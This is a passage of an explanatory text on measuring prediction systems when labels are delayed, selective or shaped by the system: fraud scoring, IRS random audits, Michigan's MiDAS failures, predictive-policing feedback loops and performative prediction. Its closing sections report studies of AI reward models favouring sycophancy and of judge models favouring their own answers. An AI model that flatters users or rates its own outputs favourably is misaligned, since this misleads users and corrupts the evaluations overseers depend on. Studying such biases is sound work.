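Labels for flagged payments usually arrive sooner because the company investigates those first. Suppose a batch contains 100 frauds. The system flags 120 payments for investigation, including 60 of the frauds, and misses the other 40. The company counts every payment without a fraud label as genuine.

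| Time since payment | Flagged frauds confirmed | Missed frauds reported | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 45 | 8 | 38% | 85% |
| One month | 57 | 24 | 48% | 70% |
| Four months | 60 | 40 | 50% | 60% |

After a week, the system seems to raise more false alarms and miss far fewer frauds than it really does. A chart of recall by month would rise in the most recent months even if nothing had changed. The simplest remedy is to wait. From old payments, the company can work out how long it took for, say, 95% of the eventual fraud labels to arrive, and then calculate recall only for payments at least that old. To spot changes earlier, it can compare batches at the same age, such as January's and June's payments, each after 30 days.

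A card issuer can also estimate the total number of missed frauds from the early reports. If 20% of reports normally arrive within a week, then 8 reports in the first week suggest 8 / 0.2 = 40 missed frauds. With so few reports, the margin of error is about ±25. The estimate also assumes that new frauds are reported as quickly as old ones were, which would be false if thieves switched to small charges that cardholders overlook.

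Precision can be measured sooner if investigators check every alert. Until they finish, the open cases can be treated like blocked applications. If 30 of the 120 alerts were still open after a week, precision would lie between 45/120 (38%), if none of the open alerts were correct, and 75/120 (63%), if all of them were.

Some labels never arrive, so waiting for them doesn't help. In one case of card fraud at Grab, only 17% of the users whom He and Loh's method flagged had a fraud label from the police, who can investigate only some cases. The 17% was therefore a lower limit on the method's precision. After reviewing flagged users without a label by hand, He and Loh estimated the precision at 87% or more, though reviewers may share some of the method's assumptions about what fraud looks like.

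### Testing in time order

A random split into training and test data lets a model learn from the future. Payments from one stolen card, or one wave of fraud, end up on both sides of the split. The model may also train on labels that would not yet have arrived when it had to make its decisions. A fairer test recreates what the company knew on a past date:

1. Choose a date, such as 1 March, and train the model only on earlier payments, with only the labels that had arrived by then.
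2. Set the threshold using the same information.
3. Score the payments made in March.
4. Compare the scores with the labels as they stand months later, once nearly all have arrived.
5. Move the date forward and repeat, to see how results vary as fraud changes.

This requires the company to store the date each label arrived. If its database overwrites "genuine" with "fraud" when a dispute comes in, nobody can reconstruct what was known on 1 March.

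The first step leaves the model with few labels for recent weeks, when new kinds of fraud may have appeared. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a way to deal with this in a system that raises 100 alerts a day. Investigators contact the cardholders and quickly learn whether those payments were fraudulent. One classifier trains on these recent alerts and another on older payments whose labels can reasonably count as known. The system averages their estimates:

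$$P(\text{fraud}) = w\,P_{\text{delayed}}(\text{fraud}) + (1 - w)\,P_{\text{feedback}}(\text{fraud})$$

The recent labels cover only the payments that the system scored as riskiest, so they won't include a new kind of fraud that gets low scores. Carcillo and colleagues also tested adding random unlabelled payments to the training data as "genuine". About 0.2% of payments in their data were fraudulent, so roughly the same share of these labels would be wrong. That may be harmless in training, but in a test, any of those frauds that the classifier missed would count as correctly ignored, which would overstate recall.

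The waiting time depends on how the evaluator defined the outcome. The domestic abuse study counted repeat calls within 12 months, so a repeat call could already have confirmed a rating from last month, but the evaluator can't count that rating as wrong for another 11 months. Counting it as a false alarm now would understate the officers' precision, even if police recorded every repeat call on the day it was made.

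## Obtain unbiased labels through random audits

Imputation, reweighting and limits on odds all depend on a judgement about how the unlabelled cases differ from the labelled ones. An organisation that controls the decisions can avoid that judgement by selecting some cases at random, with a known probability, and finding out the truth about them whatever their scores.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its blocked payments are fraudulent, and asks an investigator to release a few. The investigator will probably release the ones that look harmless, which contain less fraud than the rest by an unknown amount. If a random number generator picks the payments instead, they differ from the rest only by chance, and a margin of error accounts for chance differences. This includes differences that nobody recorded or thought of, such as a strange-looking document.

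### The inverse-probability estimator

The cases don't need equal chances of selection, because the weights from importance sampling work here too. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the lot picks case $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $y_i$ and $q_i$ as before, the estimated number of positives is

$$\hat T = \sum_i \frac{A_i\, y_i}{q_i}, \qquad E[\hat T] = \sum_i \frac{q_i\, y_i}{q_i} = \sum_i y_i$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The second equation shows that it gives the right total on average, because the average of $A_i$ is $q_i$ for positive and negative cases alike. This is guaranteed when cases are chosen by lottery, but not when an investigator chooses them.

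### Letting some blocked payments through

Suppose a fraud system marks 10,000 payments for blocking. The company lets 5% of them through at random, and 300 of those 500 prove fraudulent. Each stands for 20 payments, so about 6,000 of the marked payments are fraudulent. If the company also finds 2,000 frauds among the payments that the system approved, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{300/0.05}{10{,}000} = 60\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6{,}000}{6{,}000 + 2{,}000} = 75\%$$

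The precision has a margin of about ±4 percentage points, so the recall is between 74% and 76%. Without the released payments, the worst-case bounds would be 0 to 100% for precision and 0 to 83% for recall.

The recall figure is still too high if the company doesn't hear about every fraud it approved. If cardholders reported only four in five, there would be 2,500 approved frauds and the recall would be 71%. Releasing more blocked payments would not correct this error.

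The 300 frauds are the price of the estimate. Halving the margin would take four times as many releases and let through about 1,200 frauds. The company can reduce its losses by giving large payments a smaller chance of release:

| Marked payments | Number | Chance of release | Released | Frauds among them | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8,000 | 6% | 480 | 270 | 4,500 |
| Large | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 15 | 1,500 |

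The estimate is again 6,000 frauds, with a slightly wider margin of ±5 points on the precision. Only 15 large frauds got through, compared with about 75 if the company had released 5% of everything. An analyst who forgot to apply the weights would calculate a precision of 57% (285 of 500).

Tax and colleagues describe such control groups as a common but expensive remedy in e-commerce. The released payments can also test a replacement for the current system. If a new model would approve 2,000 of the 10,000 marked payments, it would approve about 100 of the 500 released at the uniform rate, and the fraud rate among those 100 estimates how much fraud the new model would let in. Tax and colleagues also discuss releasing the payments that would cost least or about which the model is most uncertain. This can produce useful training data, but a rule that always releases the payments the model is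 most uncertain about never releases the others, so its labels can't support an estimate for the whole group.

A control group can give a misleading estimate if somebody interferes with the lottery. If investigators notice the released payments and stop the 100 most obvious frauds, the remaining 400 contain 200 frauds, and the precision appears to be 50%. Fraudsters can also exploit the lottery by trying again. With a 5% chance of release each time, 20 attempts on one stolen card have a 64% chance of at least one success. Drawing lots once per card prevents this, although the company then learns less from ten payments on one card than from ten payments on different cards.

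### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of tax returns for many years. Its examiners check these returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and to train a model that helps select other returns for ordinary audits. Ordinary audits target returns that look wrong, so the IRS cannot use their results to measure directly how much people underreport overall.

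Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure underreporting. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much tax an audit of each return would add.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bands.
3. It draws a band by a lottery that favours high predictions, then draws a return at random from that band.
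4. After the audits, it weights each result by the inverse of the return's chance of selection.

They tested this on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating those returns as the whole population so they knew the true answer. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and the results became available a year later. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data. The bias and spread below are percentages of the true average underreporting.

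| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

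Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much tax as random selection, and its estimates had almost no bias. But an unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one year. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 25% for this method and about 10% for the mixture in the third row, which used a model to estimate the unaudited returns. Henderson and colleagues still reject such model-based estimates for many public uses because their bias is not guaranteed to be small. They could measure the bias only because they already knew the answer for every return, which a tax agency does not.

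The IRS has since cut its random audits from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024). AI models now help choose the sample. For 2021, 1,500 returns came from a random draw that could pick any return, and the other 2,500 came from those with a higher predicted tax change. The annual sample used to include more than 2,500 claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500. For a simple random sample, that drop alone would more than double the margin of error. The IRS hopes to fill the gaps with ordinary audits, which would bring back the problem of selective labels.

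The agency may also struggle to maintain the models. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS research group that produces the underreporting estimates lost 63 employees who had worked on AI during large staff cuts in 2025.

### What the auditor looks for

Random selection determines which cases an auditor examines, but someone still has to decide what counts as a positive. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, show how much can depend on that decision. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The result is a range because the IRS does not record race, and they had to estimate it from names and neighbourhoods.

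A higher audit rate could simply reflect more underreporting. To check, they needed the audit rate among people of group $g$ who underreported the same amount $k$:

$$P(\text{audit} \mid g, k) = \frac{P(k \mid \text{audit}, g)\; P(\text{audit} \mid g)}{P(k \mid g)}$$

To estimate a group's audit rate at a given level of underreporting, the numerator comes from records of ordinary audits. The denominator is how common that level is among everyone in the group, including people the IRS never selected. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the denominator from 71,878 random audits. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants at every level of underreporting.

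The researchers could also simulate other selection rules, because the random audits showed what an examiner had found on each return. The table shows what the audit rates would be if the IRS audited the same overall share of credit claimants but selected them by different criteria.

| Returns that the rule selects | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
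| Largest total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Even with perfect knowledge of each return, the racial gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error that was more common among Black claimants. The largest amounts of underreported tax mostly come from unreported business income, and the taxpayers responsible were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's selection rules are confidential, but its actual audit rates are close to those in the last row, and public documents describe its main programme for these claimants as a search for wrongly claimed credits. Changing the target would cost the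 agency more, since auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants.

An auditor with the right definition can still miss violations. GAO reports that the IRS nearly doubles its estimate of individual underreporting, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, to allow for what its examiners failed to find in the random audits. To make the adjustment, the IRS compares examiners who have audited similar kinds of income and estimates what the best of them would have found on every return. The adjustment will be too low if all the examiners miss the same tricks, and it may extend to other returns the mistakes of examiners who find violations where there are none. In a pilot on returns with income above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the usual examiners did.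 A larger random sample audited by the usual examiners would only have given a more precise estimate of what those examiners find.

### From past audits to today's decisions

Audit results describe past cases, and the labels take time to arrive. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) considers when audit results are good enough to let a system act without human review. The system approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. The company sets a limit for each kind of error, such as allowing at most 2% of automatically approved payments to be fraudulent.

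Deng first proves that past audits alone can never guarantee that today's payments meet such a limit. Suppose the company approves a group of payments based on everything it knows today, including all the scores and every label that has arrived. These payments could all be genuine, or they could all be fraudulent because thieves changed their methods this morning. The company's records are identical in both cases, so it makes the same decision, and its error rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. Even an unlimited number of past audits would not rule out the second case.

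The company therefore has to assume that risk changes slowly. Deng's stability assumption is

$$R_{\text{now}} \le \bar p + L\,\bar g$$

where $R_{\text{now}}$ is today's error rate for an automated action, $\bar p$ is the average risk of error when the audited payments took place, $\bar g$ is the average age of the audited labels and $L$ is the fastest increase the company allows for, per day or other period. The company must choose $L$ before it looks at the audit errors. Changes in the scores cannot reveal the right value, because thieves may adopt methods that leave the scores unchanged.

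In each period, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose payments for audit by lot, all with the same probability.
2. Use only the audit labels that have already arrived.
3. For each possible score threshold, take a preselected window of past audits and calculate the number of audits, the number of errors and the average age of the labels.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate, add the allowance $L\bar g$, and accept the threshold only if the total is within the company's limit.
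5. Use the accepted thresholds that automate the most approvals and the most blocks. If none qualifies for an action, switch off that automatic action.
6. If the approval and blocking regions overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send everything else to analysts, and count audits of automated payments as part of the analysts' workload.

On one day in IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments, the company would have had 6,643 audits of low-scoring payments, which were 15 days old on average. The audits found 85 frauds (1.3%), with an upper confidence limit of 1.906%. With $L$ set to zero, this was within the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. But the margin was only 0.094 points, so this threshold would fail if the fraud rate could rise by more than about 0.006 points a day, although a stricter one might pass.

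If $L$ is too low, the procedure can authorise automation when the risk is above the limit. In a stress test where the true risk was slightly above the limit, this happened at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, but up to 61% of the time with half that allowance and almost 100% with none. Setting $L$ cautiously high, however, can remove most of the benefit. On IEEE-CIS, allowing for a daily rise in risk of 2.5% of the limit (0.05 points) reduced the share of automated payments from 84% to 5%.

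More audits do not always mean more work for analysts, because each audit of an automated payment takes an analyst's time but also provides evidence that may allow the system to handle more payments alone. The table gives Deng's totals for analysts' work on IEEE-CIS with a three-day label delay. The audit rate determines how that work is split between audits and reviews of payments the system does not handle alone.

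| Audit rate | Payments left to analysts | Audits of automated payments | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

An audit rate of 5% provides too little evidence to automate many payments. Above 10%, the extra audits take more time than the extra automation saves. The best rate varied between datasets and with the delay, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

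Deng simulated the audits and the delays because the public datasets contain neither real audit assignments nor analysts' decisions. Each simulated audit revealed the label in the dataset, so the results don't account for reviewers' mistakes. The procedure gathered enough evidence to permit automatic blocking only on a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions. It never did on the two datasets of ordinary payments, even though the limit allowed 5% of blocked payments to be genuine.

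### Michigan's unchecked fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud accusations without such a test. Its system, MiDAS, went online in 2013 and ran for almost two years without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this figure is for findings the computer made.

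A further review had a less extreme result. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff had reviewed 14,454 of another 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging would give $500 for every week, and the person would appear to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

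The agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied week-by-week wages, which employers often did not do. Some reversals therefore show only that the agency lacked evidence of fraud, not that the claim was honest. This makes 47.5% an uncertain estimate of how many people were innocent, but the lack of evidence was still a good reason not to punish them. The review also uncovered the faulty rule, which a percentage alone would not have done.

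If the 93% error rate held for all the computer's findings, checking a random sample of 100 would have given an estimated precision of about 7%, give or take 5 points. The agency could have run this check before penalising anyone, without letting any fraud through. Instead, it kept making automatic findings until August 2015. By then the system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to the University of Michigan (2024), and those affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

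### Who bears the cost of an audit

Checking an accusation before acting on it mostly takes staff time, but other random audits burden people who were picked by chance.

| Audit | Who bears the cost | How to reduce it | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing blocked payments | Cardholders, and whoever refunds them | Refund losses quickly and release fewer large payments | Fraud that nobody reports |
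| Auditing random taxpayers | Taxpayers, many of whom made no error | Pay for help with the paperwork and avoid delaying refunds | Income that examiners can't trace |
| Sending patrols by lot | Residents whom officers stop, and places that lose a patrol | Use a small share of patrols and limit stops | Offences indoors, and those that the patrol deterred |
| Blind expert review of model answers | Experts, and users whose conversations they read | Remove personal details and ask for consent | Faults outside the experts' instructions or knowledge |

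A payment company can fully compensate a cardholder for a fraud it let through on purpose, but the worry and lost time of a tax audit are harder to compensate. More than half of the random audits in Henderson and colleagues' simulation changed the tax by less than $200. If everyone has the same chance of being audited, random selection at least spreads the burden without regard to wealth or race.

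Patrols are the weakest source of labels of the four. Choosing streets at random keeps the forecast from affecting where officers look, but officers still decide whom to stop and what to record, so random patrols will reproduce any differences in recording between districts. The officers' presence also changes what happens on the street.

For a reward model, the developer can draw pairs of answers at random from real conversations and ask experts which is better. The experts should not see the reward model's scores or know which model wrote each answer. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often the reward model agrees with those experts under the instructions they were given. If the instructions don't mention accuracy, or the experts can't check it, they may still prefer a confident but false answer.

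Randomly withholding help can be too dangerous. Police could learn how well they assess domestic abuse by withholding protection from randomly chosen high-risk victims, but the harm could be severe and irreversible. An audit can instead offer extra help at random. Police could keep protecting everyone they rate as high risk and offer a follow-up interview to a random sample of those they rated lower. This would help show how many serious cases they had missed, but not how many protected victims would have been safe without protection.

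## Test whether the system's output has entered its own labels

Random audits are expensive, so most organisations retrain and test their systems mainly on the other labels in their databases. For some of those labels, an earlier version's predictions may have influenced whether the case was labelled or what label it got. A system in this feedback loop can match its labels better with every version while getting worse at finding the target.

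### Three routes back into the data

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, names five kinds of feedback loop. An evaluator can group them into three routes that leave different traces in the records.

| Route | Police forecasts | Fraud scores | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output decides where anyone looks | Officers log offences where the forecast sent them | Investigators review the payments with the highest scores | Annotators compare answers from the deployed model |
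| Output becomes a label | A past risk flag goes on file as evidence of offending | A blocked payment goes on file as fraud | A judge model picks the preferred answer |
| People change their behaviour | Offenders avoid the patrolled streets | Thieves switch to methods that get low scores | Users learn which requests the chatbot handles well |

If the output only decides where people look, every label may be correct, but the places they look most often will be overrepresented. Weighting can correct this if the organisation knows how often it looked in each place. If the output becomes a label, some labels are false, and somebody has to recheck them. If people respond to the system, the labels can be correct and complete but describe conditions that the next version will change again.

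### Patrols that follow past patrols

Ensign and colleagues reduce the policing loop to one officer, two districts and an urn. Red balls stand for incidents logged in district A and black balls for incidents logged in B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

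The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. The model's assumptions favor the police, because an officer in a district with a 10% crime rate discovers a crime on 10% of visits, and officers notice and record crimes the same way in every district.

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate $\lambda$, and $x$ is the current share of red balls. The probability that the next ball added is red is

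$$\frac{x\lambda}{x\lambda + (1-x)\lambda} = x$$

On average, then, new data repeat the current estimate, and nothing pulls it towards the correct 50%. If the urn starts with $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the share of red eventually settles at a random value drawn from the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $x^{n_A-1}(1-x)^{n_B-1}$. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In the earlier example, two districts with the same crime had recorded counts of 60 and 20. Starting from those counts, A's share settles at about 75%, give or take 9 points. More starting data would narrow this range around the same wrong figure.

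Now suppose that the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. The odds that the next ball is black are

$$\frac{1-x}{x} \times \frac{0.11}{0.10}$$

so new balls always favour B by more than the urn already does. With equal numbers of balls, 52.4% of new ones are black, which happens to be B's true share of crime. But once 52.4% of the balls in the urn are black, 54.8% of new ones are. The only share at which the process can stay is 100%, with every patrol in B, although A has nearly as much crime.

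This result describes where the process ends but not how long it takes. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour and never lost any, B's share would reach 90% only after hundreds of billions of logged incidents. Real systems discard old incidents, which speeds up the process. A force with many patrols a day that dropped 1% of its stored incidents daily would go from an even split to 90% in about six years. With incident rates of 10% and 30%, it would take less than a year.

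### Why calls from residents help only partly

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can call whether or not an officer is nearby. Let $w$ be the weight on incidents that officers discover and $1-w$ the weight on incidents that residents report, and assume that residents report at the true rates. In the long run, the share $y$ of patrols that go to B must equal B's share of the new data:

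$$y = \frac{w\lambda_B\, y + (1-w)\lambda_B}{w\lambda_A(1-y) + w\lambda_B\, y + (1-w)(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}$$

Solving this quadratic for different weights gives B's long-run share of patrols.

| Weight on officers' discoveries | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates of 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct share) | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 91.0% | 99.5% |
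| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reports keep adding balls for the district without a patrol, so its share can no longer fall to zero. But each discovery still counts towards the patrolled district, so B's share settles too high. The error is small when the districts are alike and grows when they differ, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Patrols may also affect how often residents call, in which case the reports would be part of the feedback loop too.

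### A correction and what it assumes

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose discards some discoveries. After the officer finds a crime, the system draws a second ball and logs the crime only if that ball has the other colour. If A gets 90% of patrols, the system keeps 10% of the crimes discovered there and 90% of those discovered in B. New records then arrive at rates of

$$0.9 \times \lambda_A \times 0.1 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.1 \times \lambda_B \times 0.9 \quad \text{for B}$$

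The patrol shares cancel, so the records reflect the ratio of $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$. This filter is related to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator from the section on random audits. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of its district's chance of a patrol would have the same effect without discarding records. Reports from residents don't need the filter, but those from the district without a patrol must count in full to keep the balance right.

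The filter changes only the data, so a police force could apply it to forecasting software whose code it can't see. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs, with true rates taken from a study of drug use in Oakland. Assigning patrols in proportion to those rates would have sent 56.7% of officers to the higher-rate district of the two. PredPol's allocation varied widely from run to run without the filter, but stayed around the correct share with it, though it was still noisy.

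The correction works only if the force knows the chance of a patrol in each district and no district's chance is zero. Officers must also discover and record the same share of crime in every district, because the correction only removes the effect of where they went. If they log 60% of the crimes they could find in A and only 20% in B, the corrected system's estimate for A will settle at three times its estimate for B, even when the true rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail as a result.

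### Past flags stored as fraud labels

The urn contains only real crimes, but in fraud detection, a bank may record an application as fraudulent merely because its model rejected it. In the 2022 study cited earlier, Pombal and colleagues say this practice is common and simulate its effects using more than 500,000 real bank account applications. The bank eventually learns whether the applications it accepts are fraudulent, so only rejected applications receive false labels.

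The simulation ran for four rounds, starting with three months of training data and moving forward a month each time. In every round, the researchers trained new models, chose the one that performed best on a validation month, and set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of the applications labelled genuine in that month. From the second round on, "fraud" in the training and validation data meant a fraud an earlier model had missed or anything an earlier model had flagged.

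Throughout this simulation, the bank would have believed that its false positive rate was 5%. Measured against the dataset's original labels, the rate for older applicants rose from about 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The paper describes a threefold rise, but its text gives 15% in both rounds for younger applicants, which looks like a misprint.

A simplified calculation shows how the gap can open. Take 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and a model that catches 600 of those along with 5% of the genuine applications, or 4,950. The file now contains 5,950 "frauds" (400 missed, 5,550 flagged), and 83% of them are genuine. Suppose the next model learns to flag everything its predecessor would have flagged. On a new month of the same size, the bank counts those 4,950 genuine applications as correct detections, and lets the model flag 5% of the other 94,050 as well.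 The true false positive rate is

$$\frac{4{,}950 + 0.05 \times 94{,}050}{99{,}000} = 9.75\%$$

After $k$ rounds it is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 18.5% after four rounds, while the bank still reports 5%. Real models won't copy their predecessors so exactly, but in this calculation the figure keeps rising after the fourth round.

The errors also affected the two age groups unequally. Setting separate thresholds, so that both groups had the same false positive rate in the validation data, did not stop the true rates from drifting apart. Dropping older training data seemed to bring the believed rate closer to the true one but widened the gap between the groups. Deleting all past flags from the file would leave only the frauds that earlier models missed, so the next model would have no examples of the kinds that the current one catches.

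### When people respond to the prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave the name performative prediction to predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Their framework covers cases where a deployed model changes the population it will next meet. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that arise once it is in use, a model is performatively stable when

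$$\theta^{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; E_{D(\theta^{PS})}\big[\ell(X, Y, \theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. In words, retraining on the data that the model brought about returns the same model.

Suppose a bank predicts the fraud rate for one type of account and checks more applications when the prediction is higher, which deters thieves. Without checks the rate would be 10%, and each percentage point of predicted fraud lowers it by half a point. If the bank predicts 10%, it observes 5%. It retrains, predicts 5% and observes 7.5%. The next two predictions are 7.5% and 6.25%, and later ones approach 6.7%, where the predicted and observed rates are equal.

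Retraining converges here because fraud responds only weakly to the bank's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges whenever $\epsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model changes, $\beta$ how much the slope of the loss changes when the data shift, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With squared error, the ratio in the example is 0.5. If each predicted point lowered fraud by 1.5 points, the bank would alternate forever between predicting 10% and predicting zero.

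A stable model passes any test on fresh data, because it predicts a fraud rate of 6.7% and the observed rate is 6.7%. But this is the rate with the checks in place, and it doesn't measure the risk without them. If a manager mistook it for the natural fraud rate and cancelled the checks, the rate would rise to 10%.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best choice either. Researchers call the prediction with the lowest squared error after everyone has responded "performatively optimal". Here it is 17.5%, which brings fraud down to 1.25%. That is a bad forecast, but its average squared error is lower than the stable prediction's (0.039 against 0.062) because outcomes are easier to predict when hardly anyone commits fraud. An evaluator needs to know whether the operator wants an accurate forecast or a low fraud rate before interpreting a score on post-deployment data.

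Fraudsters can also respond by removing the clues that a model depends on. In another experiment, Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features that made fraud easy to detect in one group, then made them useless in the test period, as if that group's fraudsters had adapted. Of the 50 models they compared, the ones that had performed best before the change were neither the most accurate nor the fairest afterwards, because they had relied on the two features and made little use of other patterns that still worked.

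### Stable points with missing labels

The 2020 result assumes that the operator sees every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that retraining only on accepted cases can go as wrong as the model's settings allow, even if nobody reacts to the model.

The proof uses a small example that can be described as a lending decision. All applicants would repay. One feature $x$ is $-1$ for 90% of them and $+1$ for the other 10%. The model's score is $\theta x$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and some maximum $B$, and the lender accepts everyone with a score of at least zero.

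If all outcomes were known, the best available setting would be $\theta = 0$, at which the lender accepts everybody. But if the lender starts with any positive $\theta$, it accepts only applicants with $x = +1$. They all repay, so retraining increases their predicted repayment probability by raising $\theta$ until $\theta$ reaches $B$. If $B$ is 5, the model gives a repayment probability of 99.3% to the accepted group and 0.7% to the rejected 90%, all of whom would have repaid. Testing on new accepted applicants would show almost perfect predictions.

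Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data and giving each one a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment. The lender then trains the model for the worst case within those limits. The limits can come from similar accepted applicants. If the probability can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two people, and an accepted applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, then a rejected applicant who differs by one unit has a chance between 45% and 75%.

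In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each, this method came closer than the alternatives to a model with access to every outcome. A standard correction that combines reweighting with imputation failed, probably because a strict threshold gives some applicants no chance of acceptance. The method's weak point is the 0.15, because the lender can't tell from accepted cases alone how fast repayment changes among the rejected. The lender needs a small audit to justify the limits, and one of the study's extra experiments estimated the figure from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

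### Preference labels written by models

When a language model does the annotators' work, its output becomes the reward model's labels. A developer may give this judge written principles to follow, but the judge's own tendencies can still affect the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model instructed to follow the constitution written for the chatbot Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the fitted reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

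The researchers could see this because their reward was a weighted sum of named behaviours. They could also forbid a positive weight on any behaviour they considered undesirable. A conventional reward model gives a single score that isn't broken down by behaviour. If a developer trains a chatbot on that score and then has it judge the next set of answers, the tendency can enter the labels again, this time from a model trained towards it.

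Test labels can also come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a benchmark on which judge models rate the quality of 54 code directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored 15 of them. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that a model had produced 72% of the reference labels and that the paper argues against this arrangement, but writes that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

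Such labels favour judges that resemble the model that wrote them. Suppose a judge gives exactly the same scores as the labelling model, and that model is off by 0.3 points on each of the 54 directories. The judge's true average error is 0.3, but its measured error will be 0.3 on the 15 human-scored directories and zero on the other 39, an average of 0.08. The labelling model could also be less accurate on the 39, since Wahi tuned it on the 15.

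### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge model causes a more direct loop if it favours its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces the finding of this bias to Zheng and colleagues (2023), who also reported biases towards longer answers and towards answers in particular positions. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) asked models to score summaries from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a score of 3 and Claude 2's summary a score of 2, the normalised score for Claude 2's summary was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. Any normalised score below 0.5 counted as a preference for GPT-4's own summary.

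This measure doesn't account for the possibility that GPT-4's summary was better. *Who Judges Matters* warns that simple gaps like this mix bias with real differences in quality. Researchers have since found two ways to separate them.

One is to use tasks where a program can check the answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and counted how often a judge passed it anyway. Their measure is

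$$\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes}}$$

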